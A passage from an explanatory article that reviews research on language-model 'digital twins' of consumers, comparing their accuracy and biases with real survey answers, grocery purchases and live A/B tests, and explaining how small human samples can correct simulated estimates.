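The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic personas is small enough to be chance. The correlation measures whether, for each question, the people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The full data clearly improved the correlation, but it was still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins would identify the keener of two random customers about 56 times in 100, compared with 55 for demographics alone.

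Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. In an invented example, six shoppers rate a new tea from 1 to 7, and two sets of twins predict their ratings.

| Shopper | Own rating | Twins, set A | Twins, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Set A has the right average, 5, and misses each shopper's rating by 1.3 points on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.78 on a scale six points long. Its correlation with the shoppers' ratings is zero, because it gives the same rating to the shopper who dislikes the tea and the one who loves it. Set B is two points too low for every shopper, so its accuracy is only 0.67, but its correlation is 1. A firm should use set B to choose whom to send a free sample, and set A to estimate how much shoppers will like the tea overall.

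Real data can behave the same way. On one of the 164 outcomes, a rating of how little control people felt they had, the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could predict people's personality scores, also concludes that low average error alone isn't evidence of individualised behaviour. Many of the models it tested mostly gave typical scores.

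### Ten people's worth of information

Even for estimating averages, the twins were less informative than their number suggests. Across the 164 outcomes, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers. The average of a random sample of ten people has a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32, standard deviations. Peng and colleagues conclude that a whole panel of twins estimates the human average about as well as ten people do.

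Their estimate is slightly generous. Setting 1/*n* equal to 0.352² gives eight people. This also squares the average miss, which understates the average squared miss. If the misses follow a bell curve around zero, the equivalent is closer to five people. Either way, a firm can't improve the result by adding more twins, because the error is bias.

To find out whether the model or the data was at fault, the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to predict people's answers from the same personal information. Unlike the twins, XGBoost also learned from some participants' answers to the new question. Its correlation with people's actual answers stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people. The twins matched its correlation when it was trained on about 180 people, and its accuracy when it was trained on about 75. So GPT-4.1 did get useful information from the personal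 data, but those data have limited predictive value. Hundreds of questions about personality and reasoning may reveal little about how someone will react to a particular product or article.

Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and the best correlation from any configuration was 0.232. In 2026, Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 of the dataset's behavioural studies and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average. Newer models improved some measures, but did not reliably improve the ones that would let researchers recruit fewer people.

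### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues call the twins "funhouse mirrors" because their errors follow patterns. Each has a counterpart in product research.

Insufficient individuation means the twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they copied. Suppose half of a firm's customers would rate a chilli chocolate 7 and the other half would rate it 1. Twins that all answer about 4 would make it look mediocre, and the firm would drop a product that half its customers love.

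The twins also appear to stereotype. Their answers were closest to those of the personas with only 14 demographic facts. *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, on the research news site Scimex, describes the error as answering like an average "woman" instead of an individual one. For example, a retired woman who plays video games every evening might have a twin with no interest in graphics cards. The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks, because two prompts to the same model will produce similar answers anyway, and the higher correlation shows that the model made some use of the information beyond those 14 facts.

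The twins showed representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. A private bank could therefore expect more accurate twins of its customers than a discount supermarket could.

Peng and colleagues describe an ideological bias in the twins that includes a favourable view of technology. Compared with the people they copy, the twins found online ad targeting less intrusive, were more accepting of hiring algorithms and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They also rated ideas as less creative when the ideas came from humans. A firm that tests personalised advertising or an AI assistant on such twins will probably underestimate how many customers object.

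Hyper-rationality is the distortion most relevant to pricing. The twins tended to get every question with a correct answer right, which real shoppers don't. They also failed to show the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose the middle of three options. A café that adds an extra-large coffee to sell more mediums relies on this effect, but a test on digital twins would suggest that the extra size doesn't increase sales of mediums.

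Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is preselected, in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed study. Leakage probably explains the difference. A vendor that validates its twins on well-known results could therefore report human-like biases that disappear when a client tests something new.

### Two-hour interviews

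The founders of Simile got better results with different data. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The first analysis used GPT-4o, and the current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of 150 survey questions on which each method chose exactly the answer the person gave.

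| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic personas were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, as in the Columbia results. But the richest twins closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling. They also did better on several of the Columbia distortions. They agreed with the person they copied 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no personal data 64% of the time, whereas the demographic personas agreed more often with the simulation. Accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did.

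Part of the disagreement between the two teams comes from how they calculated correlation. Peng and colleagues note that the earlier version of Park's study correlated answers across questions for each person, while their own study correlated them across people for each question. Nearly every shopper rates free delivery highly and hidden fees badly. A model that gave these same ratings for everyone would correlate highly with each shopper's answers across such questions, but its ratings wouldn't show how shoppers differ.

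The current version of the study doesn't depend on that choice, since exact matches can't be inflated this way and the table includes the most common answer as a baseline. The difference in questions probably matters more. Attitudes to religion, politics and family tend to go together, and a long conversation about someone's life reveals many of them. Park and colleagues report that participants stated the answer to about one question in ten during the interview and gave a basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. The Columbia studies showed people articles, adverts and job offers that they hadn't mentioned in their earlier answers.

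Two of Park and colleagues' results should worry anyone who sets prices. The participants also played five economic games for real money, with choices such as how much to share with a stranger, and the interviews didn't help predict those choices. The twins given the most information missed by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The second result is that the extra information reduced seven of eight distortions but not hyper-rationality. The games measure generosity and trust more than shopping, but they were the only part of the test in which answers cost the participants money.

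The twins also exaggerated treatment effects. In five published experiments, the typical effect was 4.9 times as large among the most detailed twins as among people, and 8.2 times as large among demographic personas. The twins put the five effects in nearly the right order, so a firm could use twins like these to choose which of several label designs to test, but not to predict how much the best one would add to sales.

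An interview does not need to take two hours, since the match fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript. The subject matters more, and they warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting answers about fitness. Three of them co-founded the company Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. They state that they designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, and revised the paper afterwards.

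### Twins from data that already exist

Few firms have two-hour interviews with their customers, but many have years of survey answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, tested whether survey answers are enough to make a digital twin. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984, and built twins of 500 people from up to 766 answers each. Three open-weight models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, then predicted 183 other answers from the same people.

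Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 0.788, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation across people, 0.590, which is three times the Columbia figure on the same kind of measure. With one way of building the twins, Qwen 3 scored about 0.65 with no information about the person, 0.71 with demographics and 0.76 with all the personal data, a gain of about 11 points, compared with 1.4 in the Columbia study.

Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German answers are more informative about individuals than Columbia's personality tests. Drawing the test questions at random from the same survey probably helped too, because the answers to some questions help predict the answers to others. A model told that someone is a recent refugee, or rents a flat and lives alone, can infer a good deal about their work, housing and income. More than a fifth of the test questions concerned migration and integration. None of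 the survey's questions involved choosing between brands or products, as the researchers acknowledge, so their conclusion that any firm with a customer panel can build useful twins goes further than their evidence.

The practical findings are easier to apply elsewhere. Giving the model a person's raw questions and answers produced higher accuracy than giving it a written summary of the person. A summary is about two thirds shorter but loses detail. For example, one woman chose the lowest of six points on a scale of how annoyed she gets when others take her attention away, but her summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed. Adding the last quarter of the answers improved the twins only slightly. Choosing questions at random worked as well as choosing those on which people differed most.

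Researchers can also build twins from existing reviews. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built twins of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. They collected up to 1,000 of each member's posts and comments from across the site, and software passed the most relevant ones to GPT-5.1 with each question. To test the twins, they found 163 reviews in which a member had compared two features, such as two kinds of screen panel, and said which was better. Each twin saw only what its person had written before that review.

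The twins chose the member's favourite in 87.73% of cases. The paper also reports 149 correct answers out of 163, which would be 91%; 87.73% corresponds to 143. The more serious problem is that the paper compares this accuracy with a coin toss. Monitor enthusiasts agree about many things, so a model with no personal data might also score well above 50%. Xuan and colleagues found that twins without the reviews gave similar answers to one another, but they don't report how often those twins were right.

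They then put 16 conjoint questions to each twin. Panel type mattered most to the twins, followed by resolution, and they preferred 4K screens to sharper 8K ones. The monitors had no prices, so the study can't estimate what anyone would pay. The researchers also never put the questions to the Reddit members themselves, which they call the study's most fundamental limitation. The method is promising as a cheap way to find out what enthusiasts care about, but the study doesn't test whether twins built from shoppers' own purchase histories can predict what they buy next.

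### Which decisions need the individual

How much these results matter to a firm depends on what it wants to decide.

| Decision | What the twins must get right |
|---|---|
| Which product idea to develop | The order of the averages |
| One price for all customers | The share who would buy at each price |
| Which customers should get a free sample | The order of the customers |
| A personal discount | Each customer's own willingness to pay |
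| The price of a bundle | How each customer's tastes for the products go together |

A firm can choose among ideas or set a single price even if no twin matches its person, because these decisions depend on the group's answers. It may not need twins at all if personas give the same averages, but setting the price also requires a realistic spread of answers. On survey questions, Park and colleagues' richest twins varied only 87% as much as people, and their demographic personas 70%.

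To target samples, a firm needs to rank customers correctly by their interest in a product, but it doesn't need to predict the level of that interest. Ranking is where twins improve most on demographics. With the Columbia correlation of 0.20, targeting would be only slightly better than chance. That may still be worthwhile if samples are cheap and the twins already exist. If the firm has to run a long survey to build the twins, it could ask about the product in that survey instead.

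Personal discounts are the hardest case. If a customer would pay $20 and her twin's answer is $25, a $23 offer loses the sale. If the twin's answer is $15, a $15 offer gives up $5. None of these studies compared a twin's willingness to pay in dollars with what the person it copies paid.

A simulation can predict demand for each product correctly and still get the demand for a bundle wrong. Suppose one customer would pay $10 for a film channel and $4 for a sports channel, and another would pay the reverse. Sold separately at $10, the channels bring in $20, but a $14 bundle sells to both customers and brings in $28. If the first customer would instead pay $10 for each channel and the second $4 for each, demand for each channel is the same as before, but no bundle earns more than $20. Park and colleagues found that simulations overstate how strongly people's attitudes correlate. The average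 correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among people, 0.21 among the richest twins and 0.36 among demographic personas. If simulations also overstate the correlation between tastes for different products, a firm relying on twins would miss some bundles worth selling.

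## Comparisons with recorded purchases and live shop tests

Recorded purchases are a harder test than survey answers because they also depend on whether shoppers notice the product, find it in stock, and already have enough at home. A household with two jars of coffee probably won't buy a third, however highly it rates the brand.

Receipts are repetitive, which makes it hard for a simulation to improve on simple predictions. Suppose a household bought milk on eight of its last ten trips, bread on five, cat food on four and batteries on one. Anyone with that list can make a decent guess at the next basket without a language model. A digital twin that predicts milk and bread from the same list has added nothing to it. A fair test gives the same information to a simple method and to the simulation, and counts only what the simulation gets right beyond the simple method.

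### Shoppers with a purchase history

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, November 2026) reports the most careful test of this kind. It used three current models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, which accept pictures as well as text, so the simulated shoppers could look at shelves. Kim and Baek work for the company Intellicia, and Lee built TwinStore, the shop simulator used in the study, so the team was testing its own tool.

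The main data come from The Complete Journey, a public set of American grocery records that includes 801 households with known demographics. The simulated shop stocked eight products in each of the 30 best-selling categories. For two panels of 150 households, Kim and colleagues wrote personas from the records for the first 39 weeks of a year, then compared the simulated purchases with what the same households bought in weeks 40 to 53.

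Each simulated shopper represents one household. The prompt includes the household's age group, income and size, how often it buys from each category and which product it usually picks. Before each trip, the software draws some categories at random according to those rates and adds them to the prompt as suggestions, such as "needed this time: yogurt". The model also receives a map of the shop, a product list and a budget. It outputs a purpose for the trip and a shopping list, which can omit suggestions or add to them. Along the route, it receives pictures of nearby shelves. For each shelf, it outputs the product the shopper notices first and a rating of the shopper's interest in that product from 0 to 10.

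Fixed rules decide a good deal of the rest. The shopper buys the product it noticed with probability

0.5 × (interest / 10) × height,

where the height factor is 1 for products at eye level and lower for every other shelf, down to 0.55 for the bottom one. An interest of 8 therefore gives a 40% chance of a purchase at eye level and a 22% chance on the bottom shelf. The number of items comes from one of the household's own past trips, so the test covers what a household buys but not how much.

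The main score is a hit rate. For each category in a simulated basket, Kim and colleagues calculated the share of the household's later trips that included that category, then averaged the shares. If the household in the earlier example kept its habits, a basket of milk, bread and batteries would score (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.47.

| Source of the basket | Hit rate | Distance from the real mix of categories (0 = identical) |
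|---|---|---|
| Simulated shopper | 0.291 | 0.011 |
| One of the household's past trips | 0.288 | 0.009 |
| List drawn from the household's purchase rates | 0.307 | 0.009 |
| Shopper that follows fixed rules | 0.263 | 0.037 |

The main result is that the simulated baskets scored as well as the household's own past trips. But the plain list, drawn from the same rates without a language model, did slightly better. Matching past trips is also a modest result, because a basket can score higher than a past trip. A basket holding only milk would score 0.8. If a shop already has a customer's records and wants to predict which categories she will buy from next month, this test gives it no reason to add a language model.

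The model did make the trips more lifelike. A program trained to tell real trips from artificial ones was worse at detecting the simulated shoppers than at detecting the list or the rule-based shopper. For online grocery orders from Instacart, the simulated shoppers again scored slightly below the customer's own order history, 0.52 against 0.56. Always choosing the most popular aisles scored 0.41.

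### Shoppers without one

The language model was more useful when the shop had less information about a household. In a second version, the prompt contained only the average purchase rates for the household's age group and a description of its income, children, size and marital status. To test whether the simulation reproduced the differences between groups, Kim and colleagues calculated how far each group's share of purchases in each category was above or below the average, then correlated the simulated differences with the real ones. This removes habits that all groups share, such as buying milk.

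The simulation's correlations were 0.30 and 0.25 in the two panels. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, reached 0.13 after training on 383 other households, and a list based on the age-group rates reached 0.16. The regression had only a few hundred households from which to learn what a low-income family with children buys, while the language model had already learned much of this from text. The simulation also roughly matched the difference in store-brand purchases between income groups. Store brands' share of purchases was 1.16 times as large in low-income households as in high-income ones, and the simulated ratio was 1.10 to 1.12.

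All of these correlations are modest, and the correlation for the households' own past trips was 0.52. A simulated shopper looks like a reasonable stand-in for customers whose purchase records a shop doesn't have, but a poor replacement for those records when the shop has them.

Kim and colleagues next tested the simulator on two countries whose data they had not used to build it. They kept the American shop and changed only the descriptions of the customers. For Russia, they used records from the retailer X5 and simulated 30 customers in each of 12 groups defined by age and gender. Men and middle-aged customers buy alcohol on more of their trips, and the simulated groups followed this pattern with a correlation of 0.56. A model that carried over the American age pattern had a correlation of 0.03.

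But alcohol was one of three Russian measures, and the simulation did poorly on the other two. Its correlation was 0.20 for the number of items per trip, compared with 0.77 for the American age pattern. For the share of the retailer's own brands, it was −0.81, so the groups that bought the most of them in reality tended to buy the least in the simulation. The abstract includes only the alcohol result, and the other two are in the appendix. A firm using this tool to enter Russia could not have known which of the three predictions to trust.

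The Taiwanese result is a single ratio of items bought per trip. Customers who live far from the Ta-Feng supermarket bought 1.33 times as many as those who live nearby, and the simulated ratio was 1.30. The two ratios are impressively close, but the direction of the difference is easy to guess, since people with a long journey shop less often and buy more each time. Both datasets are public, so the models may have been trained on analyses of them.

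### Prices in the simulated shop

When Kim and colleagues changed the prices of half the products by 20%, the simulated price elasticity was −1.09. That falls between −0.70, a figure for items at Walmart, and −2.62, the average across published studies. A 20% price rise would reduce sales by 14% at the first of these elasticities and by 52% at the second, so falling between them is little evidence that the simulation is accurate.

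A textbook pricing rule shows how much depends on where in the range the true figure lies. If elasticity is the same at every price, the most profitable price is

cost × e / (e − 1),

where e is the elasticity without its minus sign. For a jar of sauce that costs the shop $2, an elasticity of −2.62 gives a price of $3.23, and −1.09 gives $24.22. At −0.70 there is no best price, because every increase adds to profit. Real shoppers become more sensitive as a price climbs, so nobody would charge $24, but a firm that trusted the simulated figure could still overprice badly.

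The rule-based shopper's elasticity, −0.87, was also inside the range, but its price response came almost entirely from a fixed term in the simulator and nearly vanished when the researchers removed that term. The simulated shoppers kept most of their price response without it, so the model itself was reacting to price. It reacted too little when prices changed for whole categories, with an elasticity of −0.21, outside the human range of −0.27 to −0.81.

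In a separate experiment with pictures of single shelves, none of the three models responded measurably to price when the prompt described only "a shopper", although they could read nearly every price tag correctly. Adding "on a tight budget" to the prompt produced elasticities of −2.28 for Qwen3.8-Flash, −2.69 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and −5.64 for GPT-6 Luna. The wording of the persona therefore largely determines the elasticity. Few firms know what share of their customers are on a tight budget, or which model's response to that phrase best matches how those customers behave.

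### The letter A and the top of the picture

That shelf experiment, which Kim and colleagues call ShelfSight, had another purpose. Each picture shows 12 products, labelled A to L, on four shelves, and the model answers with one letter. If it picks A, at the top left, the choice may reflect the product, its position at the top of the picture, or the letter itself.

To separate the three, the researchers moved every product through all 12 positions and assigned the letters in reading order, in reverse and at random. They then fitted a logit model, the same kind that researchers use for conjoint data, in which each option's score has three parts:

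score = letter effect + position effect + product effect.

Labelling a product A multiplied the odds that it was chosen by 2.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 3.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8.8 for GPT-6 Luna. Each of twelve equally attractive products should get about 8% of the choices, but GPT-6 Luna would choose the one labelled A roughly 44% of the time. Most of the effect comes from the letter itself rather than from being the first label, because M gained far less when the labels ran from M to X.

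Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top also roughly doubled its odds of being chosen with Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and tripled them with Claude Haiku 5.5. Among people choosing from shelf photographs, the top shelf's advantage is about 12%, which could be chance. Real shoppers may prefer a high shelf because they can see and reach it more easily, but the models responded to position in the image. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top. A company that tested a new pack in the top left corner could mistake the effect of its position for a successful design.

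The letter and position effects are easy to correct because they were much the same in every product category. A researcher can estimate them once, on other categories, and remove them. If Qwen3.8-Flash gives a cola labelled A a 30% chance and a lemonade beside it, with an average letter, a 15% chance, dividing 30 by the letter A's factor of 2.3 gives 13, so the model actually prefers the lemonade. On photographs of real shelves, this kind of correction reduced the share of choices going to the letter A from 37% to 10%, close to the 9% expected from an even split.

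The correction also improved the product rankings from Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, raising their rank correlation with the reference from 0.44 to 0.54 and 0.52, respectively. The reference for each model is that model's own preferences, estimated from other pictures of the products, and no people chose from these shelves. The correction recovers the model's preferences, but this test doesn't show whether customers share them.

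### Stories and habits

A less careful study of the same American grocery records reached a less encouraging result. Adriana Rocha, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes it in Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans*. For each of 2,500 households, she calculated 39 measures of its shopping, such as its usual spending and brand loyalty. Six models then predicted how each household would behave in 22 grocery scenarios.

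The predictions were more accurate for traits that people use to describe themselves, such as being careful about prices, than for plain habits, such as how often a household shops or how much it buys each time. Research World's *Why Your AI Persona is Lying to You* gives average correlations of 0.31 and 0.12 respectively. Rocha's explanation is that a model can play a bargain hunter, but people don't describe themselves by how often they shop. This is plausible, since bargain hunters write about bargains and few people write about the size of their baskets, but she didn't test it separately. Even a correlation of 0.31 is weak, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation between households.

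Every model was less accurate when the prompt included personality scores as well as purchase data, and removing the scores improved accuracy by between 17% and 160%. Rocha thinks that models treat a personality profile as a role to play. On this view, a model simulates a household that has bought the same ketchup for two years as an adventurous shopper because its profile shows a high score for openness. By comparison, hundreds of extra answers improved the Columbia twins only a little.

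None of the models could imitate households that always bought one brand. When the price rose, the simulated household switched to save money even if the prompt described it as completely loyal. This looks like the same excessive rationality that Peng and colleagues found in their twins. For a brand with many loyal buyers, the simulation would overstate the risk of any price rise.

Rocha's accounts include no comparison with a method that doesn't use a language model, so it's unclear whether 0.31 is better than what the 39 facts alone would predict. The benchmark is also partly inferred. In one scenario, a household's shop rearranges all its shelves. Receipts don't record how the household would react, so the "real" reaction must come from an assumption about what regular shoppers do. The study is more useful for comparing prompts than for measuring how well any of them predicts purchases.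 Its prompt comparisons are consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose simulated shoppers stayed close to real baskets when the prompt listed what the household usually bought.

### Training on what people bought

Fine-tuning is another way to use purchase data. In *Predicting Behaviors with Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Digital Twins of Consumers*, Li, Wei and Wang (2025) trained a separate copy of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, for each of 304 people, using the 400 or more Amazon reviews that each person had written. Training one twin took about half an hour and cost 13 cents. They then asked each twin whether its person would buy the 50 products that the person had reviewed most recently and 50 random products that the person had never reviewed. The twin could look up each product's price, rating, description and reviews.

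The twins were right 86% of the time. Half the products were in each group, so guessing would score 50%. The same model without fine-tuning scored 54%, or 62% when it could look up the products. This shows that a person's reviews contain a lot of information about what she buys, but Li and colleagues compared the twins only with weaker versions of the same language model. Telling a person's own purchases from random Amazon products may not be very hard. Someone who mostly buys clothes and kitchenware is unlikely to have bought a random guitar pedal, so simply picking products from her favourite categories might also work well. An ordinary recommendation system, like those shops already run, would have been the natural comparison.

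The even split between the two groups also makes the result look better than it would in a shop, where a customer buys a tiny share of the products she could be shown. The twins approved 74.5% of the products that people had reviewed and, judging by the overall accuracy, nearly 3% of the random ones. If a customer would buy one product in a hundred, then for every hundred products considered, her twin would approve on average about 0.75 that she wants and 2.7 that she doesn't, so only about one recommendation in five would be right.

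A twin needs a lot of data to be accurate, with accuracy of about 55% for people with 50 to 100 reviews and above 80% only for people with more than 300, which very few customers write. Li and colleagues also don't say whether they removed a person's own review of a test product from the reviews the twin could look up.

In *MALLES*, Wu, Liu and Deng (2026) further train one language model for all customers on purchase records from many product categories, so that patterns in categories with many sales can help predict purchases in categories with few. Each customer's prompt summarises their past purchases, favourite brands and response to promotions. They then feed predictions for the whole population back into the individual prompts, and repeat the process to bring the overall pattern closer to real sales.

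Wu and colleagues report that this method predicts which products people choose, and how many they buy, better than existing language-model simulators. This doesn't show that it predicts better than a customer's own purchase history, which is the harder comparison. Training also penalises the model for changing its answer when an input, such as the price, changes slightly. That makes the output steadier, but it is a concern for pricing because many firms want a simulation to find out what a small price change would do.

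### Tests in live shops

Purchase records show what people did in the shop as it was. To learn what a new page would change, online shops run live randomised tests, known as A/B tests. Past behaviour is a weaker baseline for predicting the results of these tests than for predicting purchases, because no customer has a history with a page that didn't exist. The simplest baselines are a coin toss and always guessing that the new design will win.

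Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT A/B*, simulated a test that Amazon ran on 2 million people. The test compared the existing filters beside Amazon's search results with a new version that hid filters that had little to do with the search. The researchers, several of them at Amazon, sent 1,000 simulated shoppers to the live website, half to each version. The shoppers ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, and each had a persona and a task, such as finding a cheap smart speaker with good reviews.

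The simulated shoppers shopped less thoroughly than people do. On the old page, a simulated session averaged 6 actions and 1.4 searches, compared with 16 actions and 6.4 searches for a human session. The simulated shoppers also bought more, with 0.81 purchases per session against 0.62 for people. Of the 500 simulated shoppers on each version, 403 bought something with the old filters and 414 with the new ones. Lu and colleagues call this difference statistically significant and report that the human test showed a difference in the same direction.

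The paper reports a statistically significant difference, with a chi-square statistic of 5.51, but its counts of 403 and 414 give about 0.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Reliably detecting a difference of 2.2 percentage points would take nearly 5,000 simulated shoppers per version. The paper also doesn't give the size of the human effect. The comparison therefore shows only that the simulation matched the direction of the human result in one test, which would happen half the time by chance.

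Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, has produced much better evidence. Its system, SimGym, builds simulated shoppers from a shop's traffic. Software sorts past visits into five types by how long people stayed, what they looked at and whether they bought. For each type, a language model writes shopper profiles that cover price sensitivity, willingness to browse, and interest in luxury, performance or ethics. Price sensitivity is based on behaviour. For example, a shopper who looks at expensive products but spends less than half as much when she buys counts as a budget shopper.

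Each simulated shopper then visits both versions of the shop in a real browser. In one session, a shopper with a taste for luxury went to a shop selling 3D-printed toys. It passed over collections of figures priced at $4 to $9 and put a $33.18 crystal dragon in its basket. SimGym runs 600 shoppers per shop and compares how often they add something to the basket in the two versions.

| Study | Shops | Human benchmark | Directions predicted correctly | Correlation with the real change |
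|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | Randomised test | 1 of 1 | Not reported |
| SimGym, February 2026 | 20 | Before and after a redesign | 69% | 0.64 |
| SimGym, May 2026 | 50 | Randomised tests | 77% | 0.55 |

In the February study, *SimGym*, Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) compared each shop before and after its owner switched to a new design. The comparison wasn't randomised, so a sale or holiday that coincided with the switch could have affected the results. The researchers left out shops where they saw such events and used a statistical method to check that the estimates held. They also chose shops where human behaviour had measurably changed, which makes the direction of the change easier to predict than in a typical redesign, where behaviour may change little.

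The May study, *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), is the stronger one because its human results come from real A/B tests in 50 shops across 16 countries. The simulated shoppers, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got the direction of the change right in 77% of the shops. The 95% interval runs from 66% to 87%, which is clearly better than chance. When the model could read the page's text but not see the page, the figure was 70%, almost the same as for the text-only shoppers in the February study. A gain from seeing the page is plausible in tests of visual design, but the intervals for the two versions overlap a good deal.

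In both SimGym papers, as with the grocery baskets, much of the predictive power came from data about a shop's actual customers. In the May study, simulated shoppers given a shopping goal but no profile from the shop's traffic predicted the direction of the change correctly only 44% of the time, and their correlation with the real changes was 0.02. In the February study, profiles borrowed from similar shops did better than no profiles, with 62% of directions right, but their correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.64 for profiles from the shop's own traffic.

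The 77% score covers only the visitors the researchers call skimmers, who look around for a while and make up about a quarter of all visits. Their response had a correlation of 0.89 with that of everyone who didn't leave at once, and 0.75 with the response across the whole shop. The outcome measured is adding a product to the basket, which many people do without buying. Neither paper compares the simulation with always guessing that the new design wins. If most of these redesigns were improvements, that guess could score well above 50%.

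The size of the errors is harder to judge, because a correlation ignores scale. If three redesigns really changed the share of visitors who add something to their basket by 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5 percentage points, a simulation that predicted 2, 10 and −5 would get every direction right and correlate perfectly, though its predictions were ten times too large. Li and colleagues don't report an average error in percentage points. Castelo and colleagues give a slope of 0.57 for their best run (a perfect match would give 1). With a correlation of 0.55, the simulated changes account for about 30% of the variation in the real ones. A positive result can give a shop owner a reason to try a design, but the size of the predicted gain isn't reliable enough to use in a budget.

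In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of survey experiments in the social sciences. It predicted the order of the effects well but overstated their size, as did Park and colleagues' interview-based twins. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

The live tests provide little evidence about pricing. Lu and colleagues changed a filter panel, and Shopify changed the look of its shops and deliberately left out cases where prices had changed too. *Agentic Economic Modeling* compares simulated choices with a regional field experiment, but only after correcting them with human data. A shop that wants to raise its prices by 5% can't infer from SimGym's record with page designs that simulated shoppers will respond to the increase as real ones would, especially since a few words about a budget can change their elasticity from zero to −5.64.

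For page designs, the value of a 77% success rate depends on how many ideas are good to begin with. The practitioners Lu and colleagues interviewed complained that a high share of their experiments failed. Suppose 20 of a shop's 100 possible redesigns would help, 80 would hurt, and the simulation is right 77% of the time about both kinds. It would approve about 15 of the good designs and 18 of the bad ones. The shop would then have about a third as many designs to test on real customers, and nearly half of them would help instead of a fifth. It would also have rejected about five good designs. If each bad design loses as much money as a good one brings in, launching everything the simulation approved would lose money overall.

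## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Simulating more shoppers doesn't remove bias, but a firm can measure the bias by asking a small number of people the same question. The firm still needs human respondents, but it hopes to need fewer than it would without simulation.

### The average gap

Much of the research on this idea uses prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. Suppose a firm wants to know how its customers would rate a new snack from 1 to 5. A language model simulates 10,000 customers, and their average rating is 4.1. The firm then asks five real customers, and the model simulates those same five.

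| Customer | Own rating | Simulated rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3.6 | 4.2 | −0.6 |

The simulated ratings of these five are 0.6 too high on average, so the firm takes 0.6 off 4.1 and gets 3.5. (A real survey would need far more than five people.) With Y for a human answer and S for a simulated one, the rule is

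estimate = average S over all simulated customers + average (Y − S) over the paired customers.

This estimate is right on average, however wrong the model is. If the model overrates the snack by two points, the first term is two points too high and the second is two points lower, so the errors cancel. This holds only if the paired customers are a random sample of the population that the simulated ones represent, and if the firm didn't fine-tune the model on their answers, because the gaps would then be smaller than they are for everyone else.

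*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) also writes the estimate in an equivalent form, as the average human answer plus the difference between the two simulated averages. Here that is 3.6 + (4.1 − 4.2), which is again 3.5. The simulated ratings average 4.2 for the five customers and 4.1 for the whole panel, which suggests that the firm happened to pick slightly keener customers than average. The simulation therefore lowers the estimate slightly from their average answer of 3.6.

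### What the simulated answers are worth

With a very large simulated panel, nearly all the remaining chance error comes from the n paired customers. The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − S) / n = [Var(Y) + Var(S) − 2 Cov(Y, S)] / n,

compared with Var(Y) / n for the human answers alone. The simulated answers therefore make the estimate worse whenever Cov(Y, S) is less than half of Var(S). If simulated answers vary as much as human ones, that happens at any correlation below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, adding them to a survey of 500 people would leave the firm with the precision of about 310.

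Later in 2023 Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic solved this problem by giving the simulated answers a weight, λ:

estimate = average Y + λ × (average S over everyone − average S over the paired customers).

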